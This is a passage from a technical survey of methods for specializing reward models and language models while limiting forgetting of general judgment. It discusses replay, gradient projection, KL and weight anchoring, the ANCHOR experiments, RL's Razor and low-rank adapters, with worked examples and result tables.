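the current model's loss minus that of a reference model. For general text, the reference is the model before specialization, so the score measures forgetting. For specialized text, it is a copy that the researchers trained on the specialty alone until it stopped improving, so the score measures how much remains to learn. At each step, the method scores twice as many texts as the batch can hold, half of them general, and trains on those with the highest scores. At the start, every general text scores zero because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet. Replay increases as forgetting appears and the specialty has less left to teach, and it reached 19 to 32% of the batch by the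 end of training.

The researchers adapted a Nemotron language model with 12 billion weights to legal text. With their method, the model learned the legal text as well as it did with a fixed 10% replay share, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. When they adapted the model to German, the method replayed the most vulnerable kinds of web text at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool, and mathematics textbooks at less than their share. Choosing texts by the same scores but holding the replay share fixed at the same average did worse, so the timing of replay matters as well as its content.

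A well-chosen fixed share can still do better on retention. The table shows results for German with Qwen3.5-9B, and lower is better in every column. The model's original pretraining data aren't available, so the researchers replayed Nemotron's.

| Method | Loss on German | Rise in general loss | Drop on tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Fixed 32% share | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
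| Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

The substitute data may explain the weaker test results. A model can lower its loss on unfamiliar general text by learning that text, which improves the score without preserving what the model knew before.

The method also needs a fully trained specialist before the real run, plus an extra scoring pass at every step. A smaller model can do this work. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches selected by a 4-billion-parameter model and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on them. The larger model's general loss rose by 0.024, compared with 0.027 when the replay share was fixed at 32% and 0.483 without replay.

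A reward-model version could use the ranking loss in both scores. If a general pair's margin has shrunk from 2 to 0.1, its loss has risen from 0.13 to 0.64, so the pair scores 0.52 and is probably selected for the batch. The method would then respond to shrinking margins before any ranking reversed. However, it could also select mislabeled medical pairs that the specialist has memorized, because the specialist's low loss on them gives them high scores.

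Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, use a simpler signal, the entropy of the model's next-word predictions on general text, which measures how uncertain they are. Their controller, ECHO, records the average entropy $H_{\text{ref}}$ before fine-tuning, then tracks a smoothed average $\bar H_t$ during training. The loss on new data has a weight of 1, and the loss on general data has the weight

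$$k_t = 0.5 + 5\,\big|\bar H_t - H_{\text{ref}}\big|,$$

up to a maximum of 10. With no deviation, the weight of 0.5 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.33$. A deviation of 0.056, the average in the researchers' pilot runs, raises the weight to 0.78 and $\lambda$ to 0.44. The pilot runs also supported the choice of signal, because a larger deviation after 20 steps went with lower accuracy on MMLU at step 150 (a correlation of −0.62).

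The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. The fixed share came from pilot experiments with a smaller model. GSM8K tests the mathematics specialty, and the MMLU figures are averages of three runs, one each for code, mathematics and reasoning.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.8 | 55.2 |
| No replay | 58.8 | 48.9 |
| Fixed share | 55.6 | 51.0 |
| ECHO | 59.3 | 51.5 |
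| KL penalty, no replay | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| Low-rank adapter | 45.6 | 55.0 |

ECHO learned more mathematics than fixed mixing, but it retained only half a point more and still lost 3.7 points on MMLU. The KL penalty retained far more but gave up 4 points in mathematics. In larger models, ECHO's lead over fixed mixing on MMLU was 13 points for Qwen3-8B and half a point for Gemma2-9B. With one run per setting, it's hard to say which gap is typical.

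Entropy would be a poor signal for a reward model. Entropy computed from the Bradley–Terry probabilities on general pairs would rise as margins shrank, but it is the same at a margin of 2 as at −2, so the controller would not respond to a complete reversal. A team with labeled general pairs can instead monitor the ranking loss on them, which rises both when margins shrink and when they reverse.

### Evidence from reward models

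The best-known published ratio comes from Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2. Meta trained its safety reward model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and found the helpfulness data especially useful for ranking pairs in which both responses were safe. Because Meta mixed the data within a single training stage, the result supports including general pairs but doesn't measure forgetting.

More recent reports often describe the ingredients of a general mix instead of a ratio of general to specialized data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* lists 82,000 pairs, including 10,000 from the public dataset HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, another public dataset that covers general questions, science, code and several languages. To generate additional pairs, NVIDIA had a stronger language model write the bad response, for example by answering a slightly off-topic prompt, and a weaker one write the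 good response. A reward model therefore can't rely on fluency to identify the better response in these pairs.

Such pairs would also be valuable in a replay set because they counteract shortcuts. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) calculate how much weight to give pairs that counteract a shortcut. They train a language model to prefer reference answers to its own, but about two-thirds of its own answers are factually right and differ from the reference mainly in style. They reverse the preference in those pairs and choose a weight that makes the effects on style cancel. With two pairs that differ in facts and three that differ only in style, the weight is 2/3, since $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. They also replay general preference pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. By the same arithmetic, 6.4 general pairs can offset a shortcut in 57.6 medical pairs only if each general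 pair counteracts it nine times as strongly as each medical pair reinforces it. Randomly chosen general pairs are unlikely to do that, at least until the shortcut makes the model rank them wrongly and their gradients grow.

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares different shares of replayed data in training a judge of images and video. The judge first learned from 400,000 text preferences by reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 20,000 multimodal preferences in which captions replaced the images and videos, with some of the earlier text pairs mixed into each batch. The researchers tested different mixes on a captioned version of VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers about images.

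| Share of old text pairs | Accuracy on captioned pairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74.6 |
| 17% | 75.2 |
| 20% | 75.5 |
| 33% | 74.2 |
| 50% | 73.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training without replay causes clear degradation, but the model trained that way scored higher than those trained on mixes with 33% and 50% old pairs, and all the scores fall within 1.7 points of each other. The results show that a modest amount of replay doesn't interfere with the new skill and may improve it slightly. Because the test measures the new skill, it leaves open how much of the judge's skill with text survived. The main experiments used the 17% mix.

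*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the use of data from earlier generators over four rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-weight reward model labeled pairs of answers in place of human annotators, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those pairs. Training on the pairs from all rounds produced much better language models than training on the latest pairs alone or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, so part of the benefit probably came from having more data. Each new reward model also started from the same base, so it had no earlier judgment to forget. Pairs from older generators did remain useful, which is a reason to keep them when refreshing a reward model.

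Cheng and colleagues found that broader data in the general stage reduced later forgetting, which is also encouraging, but they added those data before specialization. A team choosing $\lambda$ most needs to know how the replay share affects general accuracy, and none of these experiments measured this by specializing one general reward model at several replay shares.

### Using old data to correct gradients

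Old data can also restrict the direction of training without entering the loss. *HPSv3++* (2026) does this with a reward model that scores generated images. Its predecessor, HPSv3, was trained mostly on images from older generators. The researchers collected about 212,000 new human preferences on images from Qwen-Image, a more capable generator, and wanted to train on them without losing HPSv3's judgment.

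At each step, they compute one gradient, $g_{\text{new}}$, from a batch of new pairs and another, $g_{\text{old}}$, from a batch of old pairs. If the inner product of the two is positive, they use the new gradient unchanged. Otherwise they replace it with a gradient $g'$ that leaves out the part in conflict with the old one:

$$g' = g_{\text{new}} - c\,g_{\text{old}}, \qquad c = \frac{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}}{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}.$$

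In the earlier example, the reference gradient from the old pairs is $(1, 0)$ and the new gradient is $(-1, 2)$. The numerator is −1 and the denominator is 1, so $c = -1$ and the result is $(-1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2)$. For a very small step, this leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged and keeps all the movement in the second coordinate. Replay at 10% would give $(-0.8, 1.8)$, which still raises the old loss. Replay at 50% would give $(0, 1)$, which also leaves the old loss unchanged but is half as long as $(0, 2)$.

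Projection thus removes the need to choose a share. But it never adds the old gradient, so it can't repair earlier damage. It also protects only against harm that shows up in the reference batch, which here had two pairs on each of eight processors. Removing one direction from a model with billions of weights also leaves many others in which training can harm old rankings.

The table gives preference accuracy in percent on the old test set and on the two parts of the new one, visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

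| Model | Old test | New: quality | New: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on a newer base model | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After training with projection | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After a second training stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

Training with projection lost only 1.1 points on the old test while gaining 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new ones. The spread of scores among images for the same prompt rose from 3.53 to 3.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, and doubled for Qwen-Image. Margins between Stable Diffusion 1.5 images therefore probably didn't shrink in absolute terms.

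The ablation table omits the most important comparison, plain fine-tuning on the new pairs. The researchers made a single pass at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and such gentle training might have caused little forgetting even without projection. They also report no comparison with ordinary replay, which would have used the same old pairs.

The paper's main reported gain, 9.8 points on the old test (from 76.9 to 86.7), is not evidence for projection, because training with projection lowered the score by 1.1 points. The newer base model added 0.7 points, and the second stage added 10.2. In that stage, the researchers froze most of the model and trained the rest on labeled pairs and on unlabeled images from four generators. They also added a component that estimates how capable the generator is.

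### Limits of replay

Replay and projection both need general preference pairs, which an outside team may not have. Public datasets can substitute, but their annotators may have had different preferences from the general model's annotators. The team can check for this by running the general model on the public pairs before specialization. If its rankings match only 75% of the labels, training on those labels will teach the model new preferences as well as preserve old ones. Relabeling the pairs with the general model avoids this but preserves the model's errors.

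When specialists deliberately rank responses differently from the general labelers, replaying the general labels trains the model against the specialists' preferences. The team can ask specialists to review the general pairs closest to the specialty, then drop the pairs whose labels they reject. Otherwise the model may learn a compromise that suits neither group, or apply one group's preferences or the other's based on some incidental difference between the two datasets.

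Old pairs also contain responses from old generators. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends preference data from closely related models, because each model has its own writing patterns. But older responses can still be useful. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) trained language models with DPO on their own responses, on existing responses from other sources, and on both. A balanced mixture gave the best results. For a reward model, one could keep the old prompts and sample new responses, which would need new labels.

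A small replay set is easy to memorize. With 50,000 specialized pairs, 1,000 general ones, and a 10% replay share, a single pass through the specialized data draws about 5,600 general pairs, so each one is used five or six times. That much repetition is risky, given the collapse that Cohere saw on a second pass, and a larger set reduces the repetition. With a small set, the loss on the replayed pairs can stay low while judgment on other general pairs deteriorates. Methods that set the replay share from that loss would then reduce replay when they should increase it, so the team should track forgetting on general pairs that it never replays.

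## Anchoring to the earlier model

A team that receives a general reward model without its training data still has the model itself. In anchoring, the team keeps the earlier model as a frozen reference and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \beta\, D(\theta, \theta_0).$$

$\theta$ is the weights in training, $\theta_0$ is the weights at the end of the general stage, and $D$ measures the distance between the two models. At $\beta = 0$ training is plain specialization, and at a very large $\beta$ the model hardly changes. The distance can compare the two models' outputs, weights or hidden states. For outputs and hidden states, the team also has to choose inputs for the comparison.

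### KL divergence between preference probabilities

Researchers often anchor outputs with the KL divergence. A reward model outputs a single score, so there is no probability distribution to compare until the scores of two responses become a preference probability. Let $m_0$ be the earlier model's margin on a pair and $m$ the current model's, with $p_0 = \sigma(m_0)$ and $p = \sigma(m)$. The divergence between the two models on that pair is

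$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p) = p_0\ln\frac{p_0}{p} + (1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the margin falls from 2 to 0.5. The preference probability then falls from 0.88 to 0.62, and the divergence is about 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the margin falls to −0.5, which reverses the ranking, the divergence is about 0.55. The penalty therefore starts to act as margins shrink, before any ranking changes.

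The derivative of this penalty with respect to $m$ is $p - p_0$, which is also the derivative of the ranking loss with $p_0$ as a soft label. KL anchoring on general pairs is therefore the same as training on those pairs with the frozen model's soft labels. It needs general prompts and responses, but no human preference labels.

On specialized pairs, the ranking loss and the penalty act on the same margin. If the specialists prefer the first response, the combined loss is lowest at

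$$p = \frac{1 + \beta p_0}{1+\beta}.$$

Suppose the earlier model ranked the pair opposite to the specialists, with a margin of −1 and so $p_0 = 0.27$. The best margin is 2.6 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.55 at $\beta = 1$. In both cases the new model ranks the pair as the specialists do, but the margin no longer grows without limit. Above a $\beta$ of about 2.2, the new model keeps the earlier model's ranking.

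This penalty depends only on margins, so the offset of the scores can still change. It also penalizes changes to wide margins only lightly. For example, a fall from 6 to 3 adds just 0.04 nats. A developer who filters data at a fixed score can instead penalize the squared difference between old and new scores, which also holds the offset and scale in place.

### Judges, and a similar penalty on a different model

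A judge writes text, so it has a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at every token. For a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, the average divergence between the earlier judge $\pi_0$ and the current judge $\pi$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A small average can hide a changed verdict. If a judge writes 200 tokens and only the verdict token changes, by 0.55 nats, the average is below 0.003. It makes sense to track the verdict token separately.

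Reinforcement learning for judges often includes a penalty of this kind, usually with the two distributions swapped and the average taken over text that the current judge writes. *Think Twice* (2025) and *FairJudge* (2026) both include one. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a judge of scientific papers, uses the judge from the previous training stage as the reference and gives the penalty a weight of 0.1. Specialization would also need the earlier judge as its reference. But *ReviewGuard* uses the penalty to prevent over-optimization, and it describes its results as exploratory.

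The KL penalty in RLHF has the same formula, but it constrains the language model and does not preserve the reward model's judgment. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried penalty weights from 0.05 to 0.2 and found that larger ones partly reduced the language model's forgetting, though averaging model weights worked much better. *COPR* (2024) trains a language model on a series of human preference sets, using stored examples to help keep it close to the best policy for each set. Neither result is about a reward model. The two uses of the penalty are the same only when the judge is trained by reinforcement learning, because the judge is then the policy.

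### Outputs, weights or hidden states

Li and Hoiem introduced Learning without Forgetting, an output anchor that needs no old data, in 2016. Before training starts, the developer runs the earlier model on the new inputs and records its outputs. The model then learns the new labels while a second loss term holds it to the recorded outputs. For a reward model, this could mean scoring every specialized pair once, storing two numbers per pair, and adding the preference-level divergence:

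$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new pairs}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)\big].$$

The weakness is that the penalty applies only to medical pairs. It holds margins in place there, although the team wants some of them to change, and does not directly constrain margins on code or poetry.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point formally for language models. It proves that the loss of expected reward on an old task is at most

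$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum number of tokens and $\bar D$ the average token-level divergence *on the old task's text*. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two kinds of data are close. The bound is also loose for long texts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.001 still permits a drop of 0.32. For a single preference pair the corresponding limit is much tighter. A divergence of 0.17 allows the preference probability to change by at most 0.29, and in the example above it changed by 0.26.

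Weight anchors avoid the choice of inputs during training. L2-SP penalizes the squared distance from the starting weights,

$$D_{\text{L2-SP}} = \tfrac12\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2,$$

and needs only a copy of those weights. It charges the same price for moving any weight, whether or not general judgment depends on it. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, sets a different price for each weight:

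$$D_{\text{EWC}} = \tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The importance $F_i$ is the Fisher information, the average squared effect of weight $i$ on the log-probability of the model's own predictions for old data. For a Bradley–Terry reward model it works out as

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{general pairs}}\Big[p_0(1-p_0)\Big(\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

If one weight has an importance of 4 and another has an importance of 0.01, moving each by 0.1 adds penalties of 0.02 and 0.00005, respectively. L2-SP would add a penalty of 0.005 for either weight.

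Elastic weight consolidation approximates KL anchoring on general preference pairs. A small change $\Delta m$ in a pair's margin adds about $\tfrac12 p_0(1-p_0)(\Delta m)^2$ to the preference-level KL divergence, and $\Delta m$ is roughly the sum of each weight's movement times its effect on the margin. Squaring that sum gives one term for each weight and one for each pair of weights. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the single-weight terms, and it becomes less accurate as the model moves further from the original. However, it lets the maker of a general model compute the importance of each weight on private data and publish the results with the model. The file would be about as large as the model, and the maker wouldn't have to share any preference pairs.

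A hidden-state anchor penalizes changes in the vectors from which the model computes its score:

$$D_{\text{hidden}} = \frac1d\,\big\|h_\theta(x,y)-h_{\theta_0}(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. If the anchor applies to the last layer, the scoring head remains free, and a very strong anchor amounts to training the head alone. This bears directly on feature distortion. In the earlier example of a model that adds two numbers, holding the features of the training input in place forces the head to its correct value, and the model then also gets the unfamiliar input right. But when the new data changed the target from 1 to 2, training only the head did more damage elsewhere than training everything. A hidden-state anchor is therefore a better remedy for distorted features than for a specialty that overturns general preferences.

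| Anchor | What it needs | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| KL on specialized pairs | Two earlier scores per pair | Rankings on all other prompts |
| KL on general pairs | Unlabeled general pairs and their earlier scores | Hidden states, and the offset of the scores |
| L2-SP | A copy of the earlier weights | Outputs that depend on small weight changes |
| Elastic weight consolidation | That copy, plus an importance for every weight | Weights with little effect on general margins |
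| Hidden states | A frozen model to run on each batch | The scoring head, and hidden states on other inputs |

### The ANCHOR experiments

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of anchoring in reward models with a scoring head. Its method, ANCHOR, anchors hidden states. Le, Cao and colleagues study weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably check.

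The researchers used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the training pairs with their original labels. The teacher then relabeled the other half with soft preferences, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight student on those. The teacher had 1 billion weights in the Llama family and 1.7 billion in the Qwen family. All the models were trained with low-rank adapters. The researchers tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category, and the main results are averages over three random seeds.

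The datasets differ in response length and labeling as well as subject. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's labels are graded judgments from several annotators, while Anthropic Helpful's are simple choices.

If $q$ is the teacher's probability that the first response is better and $p$ the student's, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p) + \lambda\,\big[D(x,y^a)+D(x,y^b)\big].$$

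$D$ is the squared difference between the student's last-layer hidden states and those of the frozen starting model, averaged over the vector entries and the response tokens, excluding prompt tokens.

Le and colleagues compare the student with the teacher. *Raw gain* is the student's accuracy on the source dataset minus the teacher's. *Out-of-distribution gain* is the same difference on another dataset. The *net transfer score* is the out-of-distribution gain minus any drop below the teacher on the source. This deduction matters for a rival method, SEAM. Its Llama student, trained on HelpSteer3, gained 9.95 points over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

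Across both model families, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on these measures. Its out-of-distribution gain was higher than that of plain training on the teacher's labels in 18 of 24 transfers, lower in five, and the same in one. The average improvement was modest. Students fell short of a strong model trained on the target dataset's original labels by an average of 6.37 points with plain training and 5.45 with ANCHOR.

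Most of the remaining gap does not come from weak labels. Strong models trained on the source dataset's original labels also fell 5.22 points short on the other datasets, so weak supervision accounts for only 0.23 points of ANCHOR's gap, compared with 1.15 for plain training. Preserving hidden states evidently can't teach a model how another group of annotators' preferences differ. In one failure, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with the anchor scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, but matched the teacher when trained without it.

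### Would a simpler restraint do as well?

To test whether any method that keeps a model from changing much would have helped, Le and colleagues trained Llama students on HelpSteer3 with four alternatives. Weight interpolation applied only 75% of the trained weight change. Early stopping chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the source. The third halved the adapter's rank, which reduces the number of trainable weights, and the fourth was L2-SP. The table gives gains over the teacher in percentage points.

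| Method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every restraint improved transfer to both of the other datasets, and the two anchors improved it most. ANCHOR led clearly on Anthropic Helpful. L2-SP led on UltraFeedback by about a point, which is about one standard error with 1,728 test pairs.

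ANCHOR's lead over L2-SP on Anthropic Helpful depends partly on the L2-SP setting. As the L2-SP penalty weakened from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, L2-SP's gain on that dataset went from 5.63 to 4.16 to 6.16. The table uses the middle setting, which had the best source gain but the worst transfer to Anthropic Helpful. The drop and recovery also suggest a fair amount of noise. At $10^{-5}$, L2-SP's average gain on the two unfamiliar datasets was 6.9 points, compared with 8.1 for ANCHOR. ANCHOR also averaged 6.9 at a less favorable anchoring strength.

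The comparison also comes from ANCHOR's most favorable case. Its 6.7-point advantage over plain training on Anthropic Helpful is the largest of the 24 transfers, and the researchers had chosen the anchoring strength using this same source dataset. The results support the conclusion that anchoring works better than training less, but not that hidden states are always a better anchor than weights.

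Weaker anchoring worked better throughout the range they tried:

| Anchoring strength $\lambda$ | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 2.58 | 5.25 | 6.33 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2.69 | 7.10 | 6.69 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| 0 (plain training) | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

The weakest nonzero anchor strength tested worked best, so an even weaker one might do better. The students with the strongest anchor had hidden states closest to the starting model's but weren't the most accurate, so some movement away from that model is necessary for the best accuracy. Anchoring two middle layers instead of the last layer gave slightly lower accuracy in eight of nine comparisons.

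Le and colleagues also checked whether the anchored hidden states were more informative. They froze the students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear head to each, using HelpSteer3's original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the new heads were right in 59.95% of pairs with ANCHOR's hidden states and 55.06% with those from plain training. The gain on UltraFeedback was only 0.9 percentage points. In a separate test, three pairs of Llama students each chose from four UltraFeedback responses, and the anchored students picked the best one 2.2 points more often on average.

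The method adds little overhead. In a representative run, training took 4.11 minutes instead of 3.62, about 14% longer, because every batch also passes through the frozen model. Peak memory was the same, probably because a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. The frozen model is not used after training, so scoring requires no extra computation.

The main limitation for specialization is that ANCHOR holds the student to an instruction-tuned language model that had never learned to score responses, so the experiments don't test whether a reward model retains its general judgment. Like the text-loss experiments, they show that preserving a language model's features helps a reward model generalize. Testing retention would require using a general reward model as both the starting point and the frozen reference. Its hidden states probably contain more of the information needed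 for general judgment, but no result here confirms this.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Output anchoring assumes that a model whose outputs change less also forgets less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the stronger claim that the KL divergence between a model before and after fine-tuning predicts how much it forgets, even when one measures the divergence only on the *new* task. If this held for reward models, a hospital could use its own medical pairs to estimate the damage to general judgment.

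"RL's Razor" reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on six general benchmarks. When the two methods reached equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities, although their training included no KL penalty to keep them close to the original model.

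The researchers needed far more runs to look for the cause than were practical with language models, so they built a toy version. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, it only had to get odd or even right, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured forgetting as the accuracy it lost on clothing, with about 500 measurements per training method. They fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each candidate predictor. The table shows how much of the variation each curve explained.

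| Change measured | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new to old | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Hidden activations, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, absolute distance | 0.34 |

In the language models, the curve for KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in their estimates.

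The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the labels used for supervised fine-tuning. Many output distributions are fully accurate on the digit task, and some are closer to the original network than others. Suppose the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.12 for some even digit, and the odd labels 0.4 in total. Raising each even label to 0.2 makes the output always correct, with a divergence from new to old of $\ln(0.2/0.12) \approx 0.51$. Calling every even digit a 0 is equally correct but gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.12) \approx 2.12$. When the researchers fine-tuned on the closest fully accurate labels, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning thus seems to come from the output distribution it reaches. The paper proves that reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own outputs,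 converges to the accurate distribution nearest the starting point in an idealized setting, but neural networks don't generally satisfy the conditions of the proof.

The other anchors can still help despite the low figures for weights and hidden activations. A given amount of movement in the hidden states can do much harm under one training method and little under another, so it predicts harm poorly across methods. Reducing that movement within one method still helps, and ANCHOR's results are consistent with this.

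### Later challenges

Other experiments found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across two small language models, three tasks and three training methods. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on MMLU, supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers produced a larger divergence than fine-tuning on Llama's own initial answers (48.4 against 39.3) but a smaller drop on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6). The overall correlation may understate the relationship within a task because it pools tasks whose divergences differ enormously in size, but this doesn't explain the reversal on MMLU.

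*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trained two language models on invented news or on biomedical documents, using six training variants in each case. On the news, forgetting tended to increase with divergence, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation rests on six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero, and these figures neither confirm nor refute the law.

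Some evidence also supports the law. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several models on school mathematics with settings from gentle to aggressive. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the models diverged from their starting points, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law in deriving how much a model forgets when it learns from its own outputs, so that result is only as reliable as the law.

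A measure can predict forgetting well without working well as a penalty, and KL penalties have had mixed results in language models. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from reinforcement learning and found nearly the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They attribute the low forgetting to training on the model's own current outputs.

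In supervised fine-tuning, the benefit of a KL penalty varied from model to model. The experiments with invented news used a penalty with a weight of 0.1. Fine-tuning cut a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics from 37.2% to 23.9%. The penalty brought it back to 36.2% but lowered accuracy on the news from 44.6% to 37.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the penalty recovered only 3 of the 25 points lost in mathematics. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it made the decline in instruction following slightly worse. This penalty is the nearest language-model counterpart to Learning without Forgetting, and its uneven results fit the theoretical point that penalizing divergence on new inputs protects old abilities only when those inputs resemble the old ones.

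*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared a KL penalty with replay of successful answers during reinforcement learning. At the same learning rate, the penalty produced smaller gains and more forgetting, partly because it can preserve only what the reference model can already do. In coding, where the starting model could already solve nearly all the problems given 64 attempts, the penalty kept most of that ability. In mathematics, where the starting model had more left to learn, the model forgot more with the penalty than with replay.

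The same limit applies when a reward model is specialized in stages. If a team trains it on medicine and then on law, anchoring to the general model throughout, the penalty during legal training works to undo what the model learned about medicine. The team has to either replace the reference with the newest model after each stage, or anchor to the general model on general pairs and to the medical model on medical pairs.

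### Evidence on reward models

No published work appears to test preference-level KL anchoring on a reward model with a scoring head. The closest work on retention, *HPSv3++*, protects an image reward model by gradient projection, which uses old pairs but no penalty on outputs. One of its side experiments suggests that constraining scores on unlabeled data can affect retention. Accuracy on the old test stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps when further training pushed apart the scores of images for the same prompt, but fell from 77.3% to 75.5% when training pushed them together.

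The results from language models may carry over poorly to reward models, whose output contains much less information. A language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at every token, so an internal change is likely to alter some of those probabilities. A reward model yields only one probability per pair. Many internal changes leave the margins on 3,000 medical pairs unchanged, including some that ruin the model's judgment of code. KL divergence on the specialty therefore probably predicts forgetting less well for reward models than for language models, and is probably a weaker anchor. Hidden states have thousands of entries per token, so keeping them fixed on the same 3,000 pairs constrains the model far more than KL divergence does.

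Broader inputs would improve an output anchor more than a larger $\beta$ would. A hospital without general preference data can make pairs from public prompts and score them with the earlier model, as for replay. Anchoring on those pairs preserves the earlier model's margins on general prompts while letting the medical margins change to fit the new labels.

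## Adapters, merging and leaving the weights alone

Anchoring lets the general model's weights move and penalizes the distance. A stricter approach is to freeze those weights and put everything the model learns about the specialty into a small add-on, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, developers train two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The model then uses

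$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ is often between 8 and 64, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$ entries, or 0.8% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the general one until training begins.

Removing the adapter restores the general model exactly, because training never changed $W_0$. If the specialized stage also trained the scoring head, the team needs a copy of the old head as well. While the adapter is on, though, it can damage general judgment like any other change to the weights.

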